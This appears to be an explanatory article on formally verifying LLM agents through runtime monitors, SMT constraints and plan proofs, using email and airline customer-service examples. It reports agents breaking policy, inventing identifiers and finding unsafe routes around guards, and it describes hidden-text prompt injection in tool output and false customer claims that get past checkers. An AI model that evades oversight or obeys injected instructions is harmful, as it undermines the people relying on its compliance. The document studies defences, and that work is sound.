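# Making formal verification a routine tool for AI agents

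## What is proved when an agent is verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a written rule in every case that a model of the system allows. Engineers have long applied it to chip designs, cryptographic code and operating-system kernels, and in the last few years research groups have begun to apply it to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling external tools, for example to look up a booking, issue a refund or send an email. Its tool surface is the set of operations it can call, with their inputs and outputs. Its task domain is the kind of work it does, such as airline bookings, together with the rules of that work. Most demonstrations cover a single domain, with rules that researchers wrote and checked by hand, though AWS and Google now offer commercial tools built on the same idea.

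Ordinary testing samples an agent's behaviour. To find out whether an email agent leaks documents, a tester gives it a few hundred requests, some of them hostile, and checks what it sends. If nothing leaks, the tester has learned only how the agent handled those requests. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes formal verification as establishing that a property holds across all possible behaviours "within a defined model". A proof covers cases that no tester would have thought of, but only those in the model. If the model omits a route by which email can leave the company, the proof does not cover that route.

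### Why the proofs leave the weights alone

Teams that verify agents do not try to prove anything about an agent's language model. Properties of neural networks can be proved in principle, since networks follow a precise sequence of instructions much as programs do. But *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) names scalability as the essential criterion, and verification methods are far from scaling to language models.

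With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different prompts of ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs, unless a compact description such as a regular language can replace the full list. Verifiers that work directly on the weights avoid this enumeration but are limited by the size of the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit at roughly 10^7 parameters, beyond which they time out or approximate too coarsely to be useful. The models that drive agents typically have billions of parameters.

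Even if verification methods could handle a model of any size, analyzing its weights would not show whether an email may leave a company. That depends on who the recipient is and whether somebody approved the message, and those facts are kept in a staff directory and an approval record.

So the proofs concern the software around the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes this furthest. It treats the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the permitted type, and proves that the surrounding software follows the rule whichever action is returned. The guarantee therefore holds equally well if the model is replaced. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) reports a similar effect on customer-service tasks from seven domains. With the written procedure in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly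 refrained on 94 percent of the tasks that the procedure forbade, and the smaller Flash-Lite on only 45 percent. With an external checker on the tool calls, both models correctly refrained on 98 percent.

However, such proofs do not cover the meaning of what the model writes. For example, an email full of errors satisfies an approval rule as long as it was approved. Moon and Varshney therefore place truthfulness and manipulation outside their scope.

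### An email agent and its rule

For example, an office agent might have three tools. *Find* looks up a document, *Approve* shows a manager a draft and its recipient and returns the manager's yes or no, and *Send* sends an email. The company has a policy, a set of rules for the agent that was first written in ordinary language. One rule is that no email may go outside the company without approval.

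A specification is a rule about behaviour in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check it. In a notation close to the one that He, Desai and colleagues use in *Soteria* (2026), the sentence becomes:

∀c : Send. External(c.to) ⇒ ∃c′ : Approve. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.to = c.to ∧ c′.text = c.text ∧ c′.result = yes

The formula means that for every call *c* to Send whose recipient is outside the company, there is an earlier (≺) call *c′* to Approve that has the same recipient and text and returned yes. It applies to a trace, the ordered record of an agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. Suppose a user asks the agent to send price list P to Ana, who works for a customer. Here are two possible traces.

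| Call | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find("price list") → P | Find("price list") → P |
| 2 | Approve(to: Ana, text: P) → yes | Send(to: Ana, text: P) → sent |
| 3 | Send(to: Ana, text: P) → sent | Approve(to: Ana, text: P) → yes |

Trace A contains one Send, at call 3. Ana is external, so the formula requires a matching approval before it. Call 2 is that approval, with the right recipient, the right text and the answer yes, so the formula is true for trace A. In trace B, the Send is at call 2 and the only earlier call is a Find. The formula is false for trace B because the approval at call 3 comes after the Send.

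Both traces end in the same state, with the list in Ana's inbox and a manager's approval on file, so a test that inspects only the final state would pass them both. Real benchmarks have this weakness. Xiao and colleagues re-examined customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 that had reached the correct final state, and found that 97 to 99 percent broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. The violation is minor, but it had no effect on the benchmark's score.

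Without the condition c′.text = c.text, the formula would still be valid logic, but a manager's approval of one harmless note would allow any later message to Ana. A specification that is valid logic but allows behaviour the policy forbids is under-constrained.

Unlike the approval rule, which relates several calls, a tool contract covers a single call. It states what must hold before the tool runs (its precondition) and what holds afterwards (its postcondition). For Send, the precondition might be that the address is well formed and the text is not empty, and the postcondition that the message went to that address and no other.

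Engineers can use specifications while the agent works or beforehand. A runtime monitor is a program outside the agent that checks each proposed call and blocks those that break a specification. In trace B, it would add the proposed Send to the record so far, find that the formula is false, and block the email. Static verification checks a plan, workflow or program before it runs. Suppose the agent plans to find the list, ask for approval, send the email if the answer is yes, and otherwise stop. A verifier follows both branches without calling any tool and finds that Send occurs only after a matching yes, so the rule holds whatever the manager answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats static verification of whole pipelines that contain a language model as impractical at present, and runtime checks as a complement to it. Static verification is far easier for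 a plan written as explicit steps.

Evaluations of such systems often use two measures. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no specification, and safe success is the share in which it also completed the task correctly. A monitor that blocks everything gives perfect conformance but no safe success, and the gap can be wide in less extreme cases too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports an experiment in which a guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single study that nobody has yet replicated.

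### Safety and liveness

The approval rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, a rule that forbids a bad event. Companies also have liveness properties, which require a good event, such as filing a copy in the archive after every email to an outsider. In temporal logic, this archiving rule is G(SendOut → F Archive), where G means "always" and F means "eventually".

The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. Let P be the set of executions that a rule allows. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P contains a point of no return:

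σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β : σ[..i]β ∉ P

Here σ[..i] is the first *i* steps and β any continuation. Trace B reaches this point at call 2. Once the email has gone to Ana unapproved, nothing the agent does later can mend it. P is a liveness property if no partial execution α is ever beyond repair:

∀α ∃β : αβ ∈ P

An agent that has emailed Ana but not yet filed the copy may still file it on a later call. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The user's request combines the two, since the agent must not send the list without approval (safety) and must eventually send it (liveness).

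*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that monitors which work by stopping a run can enforce only safety properties, because they can base their decisions only on the steps so far. Suppose an agent under the archive rule has approval and proposes to email Ana. If the monitor allows the call, the agent may stop without filing the copy, leaving no further call to block. If the monitor refuses the call, it cuts off a run that might have gone on to file the copy. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls a monitor sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves obedient runs unchanged. For the archive rule, a monitor that only blocks can be sound or transparent, but not both.

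Ligatti and colleagues later proved that monitors that can insert actions can enforce some liveness properties. In the email case, the monitor would file the copy itself. This is easy for archiving but much harder when the required action takes judgement, such as replying to a complaint.

Designers can tighten the rule. Schneider observed that "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, while "nobody waits longer than a fixed time" is. Similarly, a company can require that Archive be the very next call after an external Send. The monitor can then block any other call, but the agent may still end the session without archiving anything. Xiao and colleagues therefore add a check at the end of the session, which reminds the agent of outstanding duties and records a failure if it leaves them undone. Static verification has an advantage here because a plan sets out the steps in advance, so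 a verifier can prove that every path through Send reaches Archive. The proof covers only the plan, however, and the agent may depart from it.

Some rules are not properties of single traces. For example, an email reveals something about salaries if its text would have been different had the salaries been different, and a single run cannot show whether that is true. For information flow, Schneider substitutes a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as a ban on sending anything after the program has read a file, though this also blocks many harmless messages.

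### The engines

An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. To check a single call, a program gives the solver the rule and the facts (the recipient is Ana, Ana is external, the record holds no approval). If no assignment of values satisfies them all, the call breaks the rule. To check every possible call, one asks the solver to find a call that the monitor's code would allow but the rule forbids. A result of "unsatisfiable" amounts to a proof that no such call exists. Otherwise, the solver returns a concrete example that someone can examine. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), translates rules about the order of calls into first-order logic, and Xiao and colleagues report that it solves an SMT query over the trace at each call.

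A model checker, such as the well-known SPIN or NuSMV, searches the reachable states of a finite model for one that breaks the rule. For the email agent, the model would be a graph of workflow steps. For a single draft, the rule would reduce to an automaton with two states, "not yet approved" and "approved", in which an external Send from "not yet approved" is an error. The checker steps through the graph and the automaton together and reports any path that ends in the error. *Agentproof* (2026) applies this construction to workflow graphs that it extracts from existing agent frameworks. The number of states grows very fast with the number of variables, so the model usually has to leave out detail.

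In a program verifier such as Dafny, the programmer annotates code with preconditions, postconditions and invariants (statements that stay true on each pass through a loop), and the tool tries to prove that the code meets them, usually with an SMT solver. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq handles mathematics in general, leaves more of the argument to its author and checks every step with a small kernel. Writing invariants and proofs used to be the main work, but language models now do much of it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that this is acceptable because the kernel rejects a wrong proof and the verifier rejects an invariant that does not hold, so nobody needs to trust the model that proposed them. Language models also translate policies into formal rules, a step known as autoformalisation, but these checks do not establish that the translation is correct,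 so a mistranslated rule can still have a valid proof.

### Four objects, each with its own trusted base

Every proof takes some things for granted, including the specification and the model of the tools. These make up its trusted base, and they must all be right for the proof to show what it is meant to show. What the trusted base includes depends on whether the proof is about a single call, a plan, the agent framework or the policy text.

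The monitor checks one call at a time, and each result covers only that call in that run. Relying on the result means trusting the formula, the monitor's code, the record of earlier calls, the facts behind the predicates, and that every Send passes through the monitor. Suppose the directory lists the all-staff address as internal, but mail sent there is forwarded to a contractor's private mailbox. The formula holds, so the monitor allows the call, and the email leaves the company without approval. In Oracle's reference design for cloud operations, the effectiveness of the checks also depends on the accuracy of the facts supplied. Harm can also occur without a forbidden call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which text hidden in a tool's output tries to steer the agent. Their checker, built without knowledge of the attacks, cut the success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent, and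 82 percent of the attacks it missed contained no malicious tool call.

For a plan, the trusted base also includes the tool contracts. No tool has run yet, so the verifier has to rely on postconditions for what each call will return. If Approve returns yes on an out-of-office reply, every proof that relied on that answer no longer applies. He and colleagues guard against this by comparing actual results with the postconditions during execution. If they differ, the system aborts, because the contracts were wrong and the plan's proof is therefore invalid. They also keep a monitor to check that the agent follows the plan.

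The agent framework is the software that turns a model's output into tool calls. A proof about the framework can cover every action that a model might choose, as in Moon and Varshney's work, so the trusted base no longer includes the model. It still includes the policy, the mapping between the abstract model and the real program, the Dafny verifier and compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every effect on the outside world goes through the framework. That assumption is easy to break. If the email agent also has a general-purpose shell, it can send mail from the command line, and a proof about Send doesn't prevent this. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a generic shell operation voids the guarantee.

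One can also verify the policy text by itself, without an agent. Suppose the company adds a rule that security alerts must go to an outside auditor without waiting for approval. This contradicts the approval rule, and a solver can detect the conflict by testing whether both rules can hold in the same situation. Oracle's design also checks for unreachable rules, missing cases and redundancy. The trusted base is comparatively small (the solver, the vocabulary and the translation from prose), but the result is also modest, because even a rule book that permits everything is free of contradictions.

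Some of these bases are easier to reuse than others. The engines work in every domain. Xiao and colleagues' compiled rules apply unchanged to any model that shares the same tool interface, and He and colleagues reuse their validated specifications across tasks within a domain. A new tool, however, needs a contract and perhaps new predicates like External, and an agent that moves from office email to mortgage checks must follow a different policy, which somebody has to formalise and compare with the original wording. Whether verification can become an ordinary engineering tool therefore depends on which parts engineers must rebuild, and check again by hand, for each new tool and domain.

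## Airline service rules written as solver constraints

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, wrote the service rules of a simulated airline as constraints for the Z3 solver and used them to check an agent's tool calls before execution. They studied one task domain and finished the rules by hand. The airline's policy is public, so other groups have encoded the same text by other methods, and their results help explain what worked and what didn't in this study.

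### The airline benchmark

The airline is part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service desks that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed at the company Sierra. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In each of its 50 tasks, a second language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as booking the same flight as last time for no more than $500. Winston and colleagues count 13 tools, while Barres and colleagues list six that write to the database and six that only read it. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, 1,242 words of ordinary English on bookings, changes, cancellations, baggage and compensation.

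The tools do not enforce this policy. According to its text, the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, and the agent must do so before making the call. If the agent cancels a ticket against the rules, the cancellation goes through.

The benchmark scores a task mainly by comparing the final database with an answer key. Its measure of consistency, pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* separate trials, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. Calls that write to the database largely decide the outcome. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared runs on an earlier version of the benchmark with correct reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in the number of write calls cut the odds of success by 96 percent, while each additional mismatch in read calls cut them by 19 percent. This supports focusing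 a checker on write calls.

### How a call reaches the solver

Before the agent starts, Winston and colleagues use a language model to help translate the policy into SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The constraints refer to the arguments of a proposed tool call and to facts the agent can observe, such as the cabin class of a ticket. An expert also prepares a schema for each tool, listing the values the solver needs to check a call to it. For the cancellation tool, these would include the time of booking, the cabin, the insurance, the customer's reason, and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

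The framework intercepts each call the agent proposes before it reaches the tool. Another language model, GPT-4o, reads the conversation and fills in the values. Z3 then checks whether the constraints, the values and the proposed call can all be true together. If they can, Z3 returns *sat* (satisfiable) and the call goes ahead. Otherwise it returns *unsat* and the framework blocks the call.

When Z3 returns *unsat*, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that contradict one another on their own. The framework puts these constraints into a new prompt, and the agent has up to three attempts to produce a call that passes. An agent that tried to cancel an old economy ticket would see the cancellation rule next to the booking time. It could then refuse the customer or ask whether another ground for cancelling applies.

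### Four attempts at translation

Winston and colleagues tried four designs for translating the policy, and none produced constraints they could use without changes. One design used AWS's tool for turning policy documents into logic. It produced about 600 lines, which a language model rated as covering about 95 percent of the policy. Winston and colleagues still had to tune the final constraints by hand.

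A coverage figure like this is weak evidence that the translation is correct. It indicates that most sentences of the policy have some counterpart in the logic, but those counterparts can be wrong. A language model also produced the figure by reading both texts, which relies on the same kind of judgement that produced the translation. And the missing 5 percent may matter a great deal if it includes, say, the rule against cancelling a trip the customer has already begun.

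*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counts the errors a language model makes when it translates this policy. The paper's compiler had an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters extract rules from the airline text five times, producing 79 candidates. Of these, 29 had structural faults, meaning they named real tools but could not work as written. One required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status. Others depended on arguments that their tools do not accept. In the benchmark's retail domain, a rule to authenticate the customer before any action blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded past that step.

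The problem persisted when Yu and colleagues used a stronger, frontier model. Six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument their tool lacks, and one rule would have refused every call to every airline tool. Comparing each rule with the tool definitions revealed all these faults without a solver. After rules were repaired or rejected and duplicates were merged, ten airline rules remained.

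But a rule can pass such checks and still misstate the policy. The compiler turned the sentence that basic economy flights cannot be modified into a ban on using the flight-update tool for any basic economy ticket. Yu and colleagues found that this ban is broader than the sentence. This is probably because the policy elsewhere lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights, and the same tool changes both flights and cabins.

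Some policy sentences have no single correct translation into constraints. For example, the agent must list the details of any database change and obtain an explicit yes, but it is unclear whether one yes covers three changes approved at once. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3 percent of an unguarded agent's write calls broke the policy if each change needs its own yes, compared with 36.8 percent under the more permissive reading. A solver cannot determine which reading the airline intended. While auditing the results of their Soteria system on the same benchmark, He and colleagues also found and corrected wrongly encoded rules.

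### The 24-hour rule

Winston and colleagues use the cancellation policy to illustrate under-constrained rules. The benchmark fixes the current time at 15:00 on 15 May 2024. Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket at 09:00 the day before and now wants to cancel. The booking is 30 hours old, the customer has no insurance, the airline has not cancelled the flight, and the trip has not begun. The policy requires the agent to refuse the request.

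A translator might begin with the sentence "If booked within 24 hours, cancellation is allowed." With *age* for the hours since booking and *allowed* for permission to cancel, this becomes:

age ≤ 24 ⇒ allowed

The solver also receives *age = 30* from the conversation and *allowed = true* because the agent proposes to cancel. An implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. Here the left side is false, so the rule holds and all three statements can be true together. Z3 returns *sat*, and the agent cancels a ticket that the policy does not allow it to cancel.

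This rule can never block a cancellation. Every proposal to cancel sets *allowed* to true, which makes the implication true regardless of the booking's age. The most obvious test, a ten-hour-old booking, would not expose the fault, because *sat* is the right answer in that case.

Replacing "if" with "if and only if" changes the result:

allowed ⇔ age ≤ 24

Now *age = 30* makes the right side false, so *allowed* must be false, but the proposed call requires it to be true. Z3 returns *unsat*, with a core made up of the rule, the age and the call, and the framework blocks the cancellation.

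For the airline's actual policy, even this version is wrong. Barres and colleagues' text gives four grounds for cancelling: a booking made in the last 24 hours, a flight that the airline has cancelled, a business ticket, or insurance that covers the customer's reason. None of them applies once the customer has flown any part of the trip. A correct rule has to contain all of this:

allowed ⇔ ¬flown ∧ (age ≤ 24 ∨ airline_cancelled ∨ business ∨ (insured ∧ reason_covered))

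The table shows what the solver would return for a proposed cancellation under each version. The last column matches the policy.

| Booking | "If" within 24 hours | "If and only if" within 24 hours | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours old, economy, no insurance | sat | unsat | unsat |
| 30 hours old, business | sat | unsat | sat |
| 30 hours old, economy, insured, customer is ill | sat | unsat | sat |
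| 10 hours old, economy, first leg flown | sat | sat | unsat |

Using "if and only if" commits the writer to a complete list of grounds, so they must first gather every exception in the document, including those in other paragraphs. If the airline later adds a fifth ground, somebody must edit this formula, because a separate new rule allowing the cancellation would contradict it.

The harm a one-way rule does also depends on what the solver checks. Winston and colleagues check whether the rules, the facts and the call can all be true together. A stricter check would assume that the call is *not* allowed and look for a contradiction. For the 30-hour-old booking there is none, because the one-way rule grants nothing to old bookings. The rules therefore don't imply permission, and a monitor that blocks by default would stop the call. Under this check, if the rules omit a valid ground for cancellation,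 the monitor wrongly refuses the request. The customer will probably complain about that, whereas a wrongful cancellation may go unnoticed.

Yu and colleagues avoid the error by letting the language model write only the conditions under which the monitor should block a call, so it cannot express a one-way permission. They introduced this restriction after free-form rules had blocked the very cases that the policy permits, and such inversions then disappeared from their output.

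A related mistake remained in the benchmark's telecom domain. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. Replay works well for catching rules that block too much, but it would miss the one-way 24-hour rule, which blocks nothing.

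### Results with GPT-4.1

Winston and colleagues tested the checker with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The checker reduced the share of invalid write calls from about half to 29 percent. The number of correct write calls also fell somewhat, so the checker prevented some legitimate work. Overall task accuracy stayed about the same, and the agent became more consistent over four trials of the same task.

The remainder of 29 percent probably comes from missing or weak rules and from wrongly extracted values, since Z3's own answers are reliable.

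Yu and colleagues report a much larger effect on the same airline tasks. Their monitor cut violations from 234 of 353 write calls to 3 of 116, and the number of tasks their agent solved in every trial rose significantly, whether it had two, three or four trials per task. The two studies are not directly comparable because they used different agents and Yu and colleagues scored violations against their own encoding of the policy. Still, their checker was simpler, used no solver and left far fewer violations by its own measure. This suggests that many of the violations that remained in Winston and colleagues' study came from its particular rules and extraction.

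The models are now old. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Barres and colleagues measured its success rate on the airline tasks at 56 percent. Sierra reported in 2026 that frontier models routinely exceed 80 percent on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. A checker can do little for an agent that seldom proposes a forbidden call. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built another checker from the same airline policy. It raised pass^1 from 0.39 to 0.54 for a 235-billion-parameter agent but made no difference for a 35-billion-parameter agent that rarely broke the policy. It is unknown how much a current frontier agent would gain from Winston and colleagues' checker.

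The benchmark adds uncertainty. It has 50 tasks, so a single task moves the success rate by two points. The cleaned set of the original airline tasks on Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the 50, because the others have faults such as answer keys that include cancellations the policy forbids. Cuadron and colleagues describe a key that includes a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, even though the policy requires the customer to have changed or cancelled the booking and this customer had done neither. If a checker correctly blocks such a call, the agent fails the task.

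Barres and colleagues revised the tasks for τ²-bench, but they also found that the simulated customer made errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 13 of them serious enough to prevent success. τ³-bench fixed more tasks, and Barres dates it to 18 March 2026, two days before Winston and colleagues submitted their paper. The paper's results therefore almost certainly predate these fixes, and the modest fall in correct calls is hard to interpret.

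### When the extracted facts are wrong

Suppose the full cancellation rule is in place and the customer with the 30-hour-old booking says, "I only booked this morning." If GPT-4o accepts this claim, the solver receives *age = 6* and returns *sat*, which is correct for a six-hour-old booking. The solver finds no conflict, so the retry step never begins, and the log shows a call that passed a formal check.

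SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page from a company that sells policy enforcement, describes three such cases from the benchmark. In one, the customer claims to have booked that morning, but the record shows a date 13 days earlier. In another, the customer lies about having insurance. The third concerns a basic economy ticket whose holder also has a business-class reservation. If the extraction takes the cabin from the wrong reservation, *business* becomes true and the solver approves the cancellation.

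Errors in the other direction block legitimate requests. The agent then receives a precise description of a conflict that does not exist, and may confidently explain it to the customer.

If the extraction gives no booking time and the framework runs the check anyway, *age* is a free variable, so Z3 may assign it any number, such as ten, and return *sat* even under the full rule. In Yu and colleagues' checker, a precondition blocks a call until the supporting fact appears, but a prohibition lets the call pass when the fact is missing. Their compiler therefore favours preconditions for matters such as confirmation and authorisation.

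One remedy is to read facts from the database's current records, as Zhang and colleagues' checker does, so that a customer's false claim about the booking date has no effect. Yu and colleagues' system accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, and ignores anything the agent asserts. This also defeats an attack in which hidden text persuades the agent to declare that the customer has approved a transfer.

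The database can supply the cabin, the insurance and the booking time, but some facts exist only in the conversation, such as the customer's reason for cancelling and whether "fine, go ahead" counts as an explicit yes. The insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons. If a customer wants to cancel because a parent is in hospital, somebody has to decide whether that is a health reason before *reason_covered* has a value, and the solver takes that decision as given.

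Enforcing a language model's judgement about free text can do more harm than leaving that judgement to the agent. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from free text when to act. Their checker relied on a language model to interpret each message. When the checker enforced those interpretations, the 35-billion-parameter agent did worse than it did with the plain conversation and no checker.

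### A second airline, a second domain, a new tool

For a second airline, the interception code, the solver and the retry loop would need little change. If that airline used the same booking software, most of the tool schemas would carry over too. A rule that differs only in a number, such as 48 hours instead of 24, is quick to edit. Adding a ground for cancelling requires changing the "if and only if" constraint that defines when cancellation is allowed.

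*PROBE* (2026), a study of policy auditing, shows how far airlines' rules can differ. Its simulated flight-booking desk has eight tools and 20 policies. Some policies resemble rules in τ²-bench, such as the limit on passengers and confirmation before a change. Others, on restricted destinations, connection times and the secrecy of internal fare codes, have no counterpart there and would need new variables as well as new constraints. Most of a second airline's rules would probably still suit a solver, since simple programs can check 16 of the 20 policies against tool calls, replies and the database. For the other four, including explicit confirmation, *PROBE* used a language model as a judge during training.

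Fewer of the airline rules carry over to a different domain. Barres and colleagues' retail rules don't involve cabins or insurance. A customer may cancel an order only while it is pending, and only because it is no longer needed or was a mistake. A few general rules recur almost word for word, including that the agent must get confirmation before any change and hand over to a human when a request is beyond its powers. For each domain, a person must still give Yu and colleagues' compiler a vocabulary of conditions and two tables that link those conditions to tools and arguments. The vocabulary contained 34 conditions across three τ²-bench domains.

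Adding a tool requires writing its schema and constraints and rechecking the policy clauses that apply to many tools. Suppose the airline adds a tool for paid upgrades. An upgrade changes the cabin, and the policy forbids cabin changes after the customer has flown any part of the trip. If the existing constraint names only the flight-update tool, a customer halfway through a journey could upgrade through the new tool, because the solver would have no rule to check that call against.

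## SOTERIA: plans proved before any tool is called

When a monitor blocks a call, the agent still has to find another way to meet the customer's request. Winston and colleagues' checker tells the agent which rules its call broke but doesn't suggest an alternative. SOTERIA, which He and colleagues built at Princeton and the data company Snowflake, has the agent write a plan first and tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules before any tool runs. If the agent is then blocked, it can use the plan to see what to do next. An experiment on the "verifier tax" provides the best-known evidence that blocking alone is not enough.

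### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench. As mentioned earlier, a guard blocked most unsafe actions in this experiment, but agents rarely completed tasks safely. In the simplest of the three designs, the agent called tools directly. The other two added a planner and a verifier, and one of them also included the policy rules in the verifier's prompt. A single language model played every role, so the verifier used no solver or formal rules. If it rejected a proposal, the agent had up to three attempts, after which the last proposal ran anyway.

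In retail, the verifier stopped 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals. But the agent's safe success rate with the policy-aware verifier was only 0.6 percent, and the highest safe success rate for any model and design in the study was 5.3 percent.

These figures do not show that blocking ruined the agents' work. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B's safe success was already zero in both domains, and GLM-4-9B's was 0.7 percent in airline and 2.6 percent in retail. Adding a verifier changed overall completion, safe or unsafe, by less than four percentage points. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for episodes with neither. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

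Most violations in retail involved invented identifiers. In one conversation, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. Dantas and colleagues interpret such inventions as attempts to get around a block, but this agent had no verifier to block it. A verifier would probably have allowed the call, because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer. Sah and colleagues propose a programmed check that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session.

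Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating and note that it has not been replicated. They cite a similar pattern on another benchmark, where the best agent completed fewer than 40 percent of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, though no guard was blocking its actions. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), by contrast, small Python checks on tool arguments and database state raised both task success and safety, because the blocked calls would have corrupted the database beyond recovery. Blocking therefore does not always reduce success, but an agent still needs to know what to do when a call is blocked.

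### A plan that a verifier can read

He and colleagues prepare each domain once. A language model drafts tool contracts and policy formulas from the policy text and the tool definitions. The researchers then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and write any missing formulas by hand. Like the email approval rule, most formulas allow one kind of call only after a matching call of another kind. An additional symbol, ⇝, records where a value came from. A rule can use it to require that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which excludes an amount the agent made up.

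For each request, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the work. Each edge leads from one stage to the next and carries at most one action, such as a tool call. An edge may also have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far. A path ends in an accepting stage, where the task is complete, or in a halting stage, where the agent cannot safely continue. The graph cannot contain cycles, so the verifier can follow every path to its end.

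SOTERIA uses Dafny to check three things: that every call meets its tool's contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. For each stage *s*, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known about the plan's variables at that point. Following an edge with guard *g* and a tool call adds the guard and the tool's postcondition *Q*:

Σ(next) = Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q

Where several edges lead to the same stage, SOTERIA joins their formulas with "or". The contract check requires Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P for every call, where g is the guard and P is the tool's precondition. The progress check requires Σ(s) to be satisfiable at every stage before the end, since otherwise no run can reach that stage. It also requires Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, where g₁ to gₙ are the guards on the edges leaving s, so that at least one edge is always open.

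The policy check needs a history of calls, which the plan's variables do not contain, so SOTERIA adds a "ghost state", a set of records that exists only in the proof. It holds a step counter, a log of the calls that appear in the formulas, and a map of which tool results contributed to each variable. At the end of every path, Dafny must prove all the policy formulas from these records.

### The cancellation plan that skips a check

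He and colleagues illustrate the method with a request to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified policy, the agent must confirm that the customer has not flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The agent proposes this plan:

| Stage | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | resv = Get-Resv(rid) | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time) | CHECK_RULES |
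| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason) | DONE |

The plan looks reasonable, and it passes the progress check. During verification, the value of *hrs* at CHECK_RULES is unknown, but it must be either at most 24 or greater than 24, so one of the two edges is always open.

The policy check fails. The rule on flown flights requires every call to Cancel-Resv to have an earlier call to No-Flown, a tool that returns *true* if the customer has flown none of the flights. Let C be the proof's log of cancellations and N its log of No-Flown calls, with entries numbered from zero. At the end of each path, Dafny has to prove:

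∀i < |C| ∃j < |N| : N[j].step < C[i].step ∧ N[j].rid = C[i].rid ∧ N[j].result = true

On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, C is empty, so the formula holds automatically. On the path to DONE, Get-Resv runs at step 0, Hours-Diff at step 1 and Cancel-Resv at step 2. C therefore has one entry, and the formula requires a matching entry in N. But the plan never calls No-Flown, so N is empty and the formula is false. Dafny reports the error, and SOTERIA sends the planner a message that names the broken rule, all before the agent has looked up the reservation.

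The repaired plan has to call No-Flown after LOOKUP and branch on the result, going on to CHECK_AGE if it is *true* and to NOT_PERMITTED otherwise. The result is then known to be *true* on every path that reaches Cancel-Resv, so the proof succeeds. If the plan called No-Flown but ignored the result, N would have an entry with the right reservation and an earlier step, but the entry's result could be *false*, so Dafny still could not prove the formula.

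The planner has up to eight retries in the main experiments. If no version passes every check, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove.

### Reusable parts

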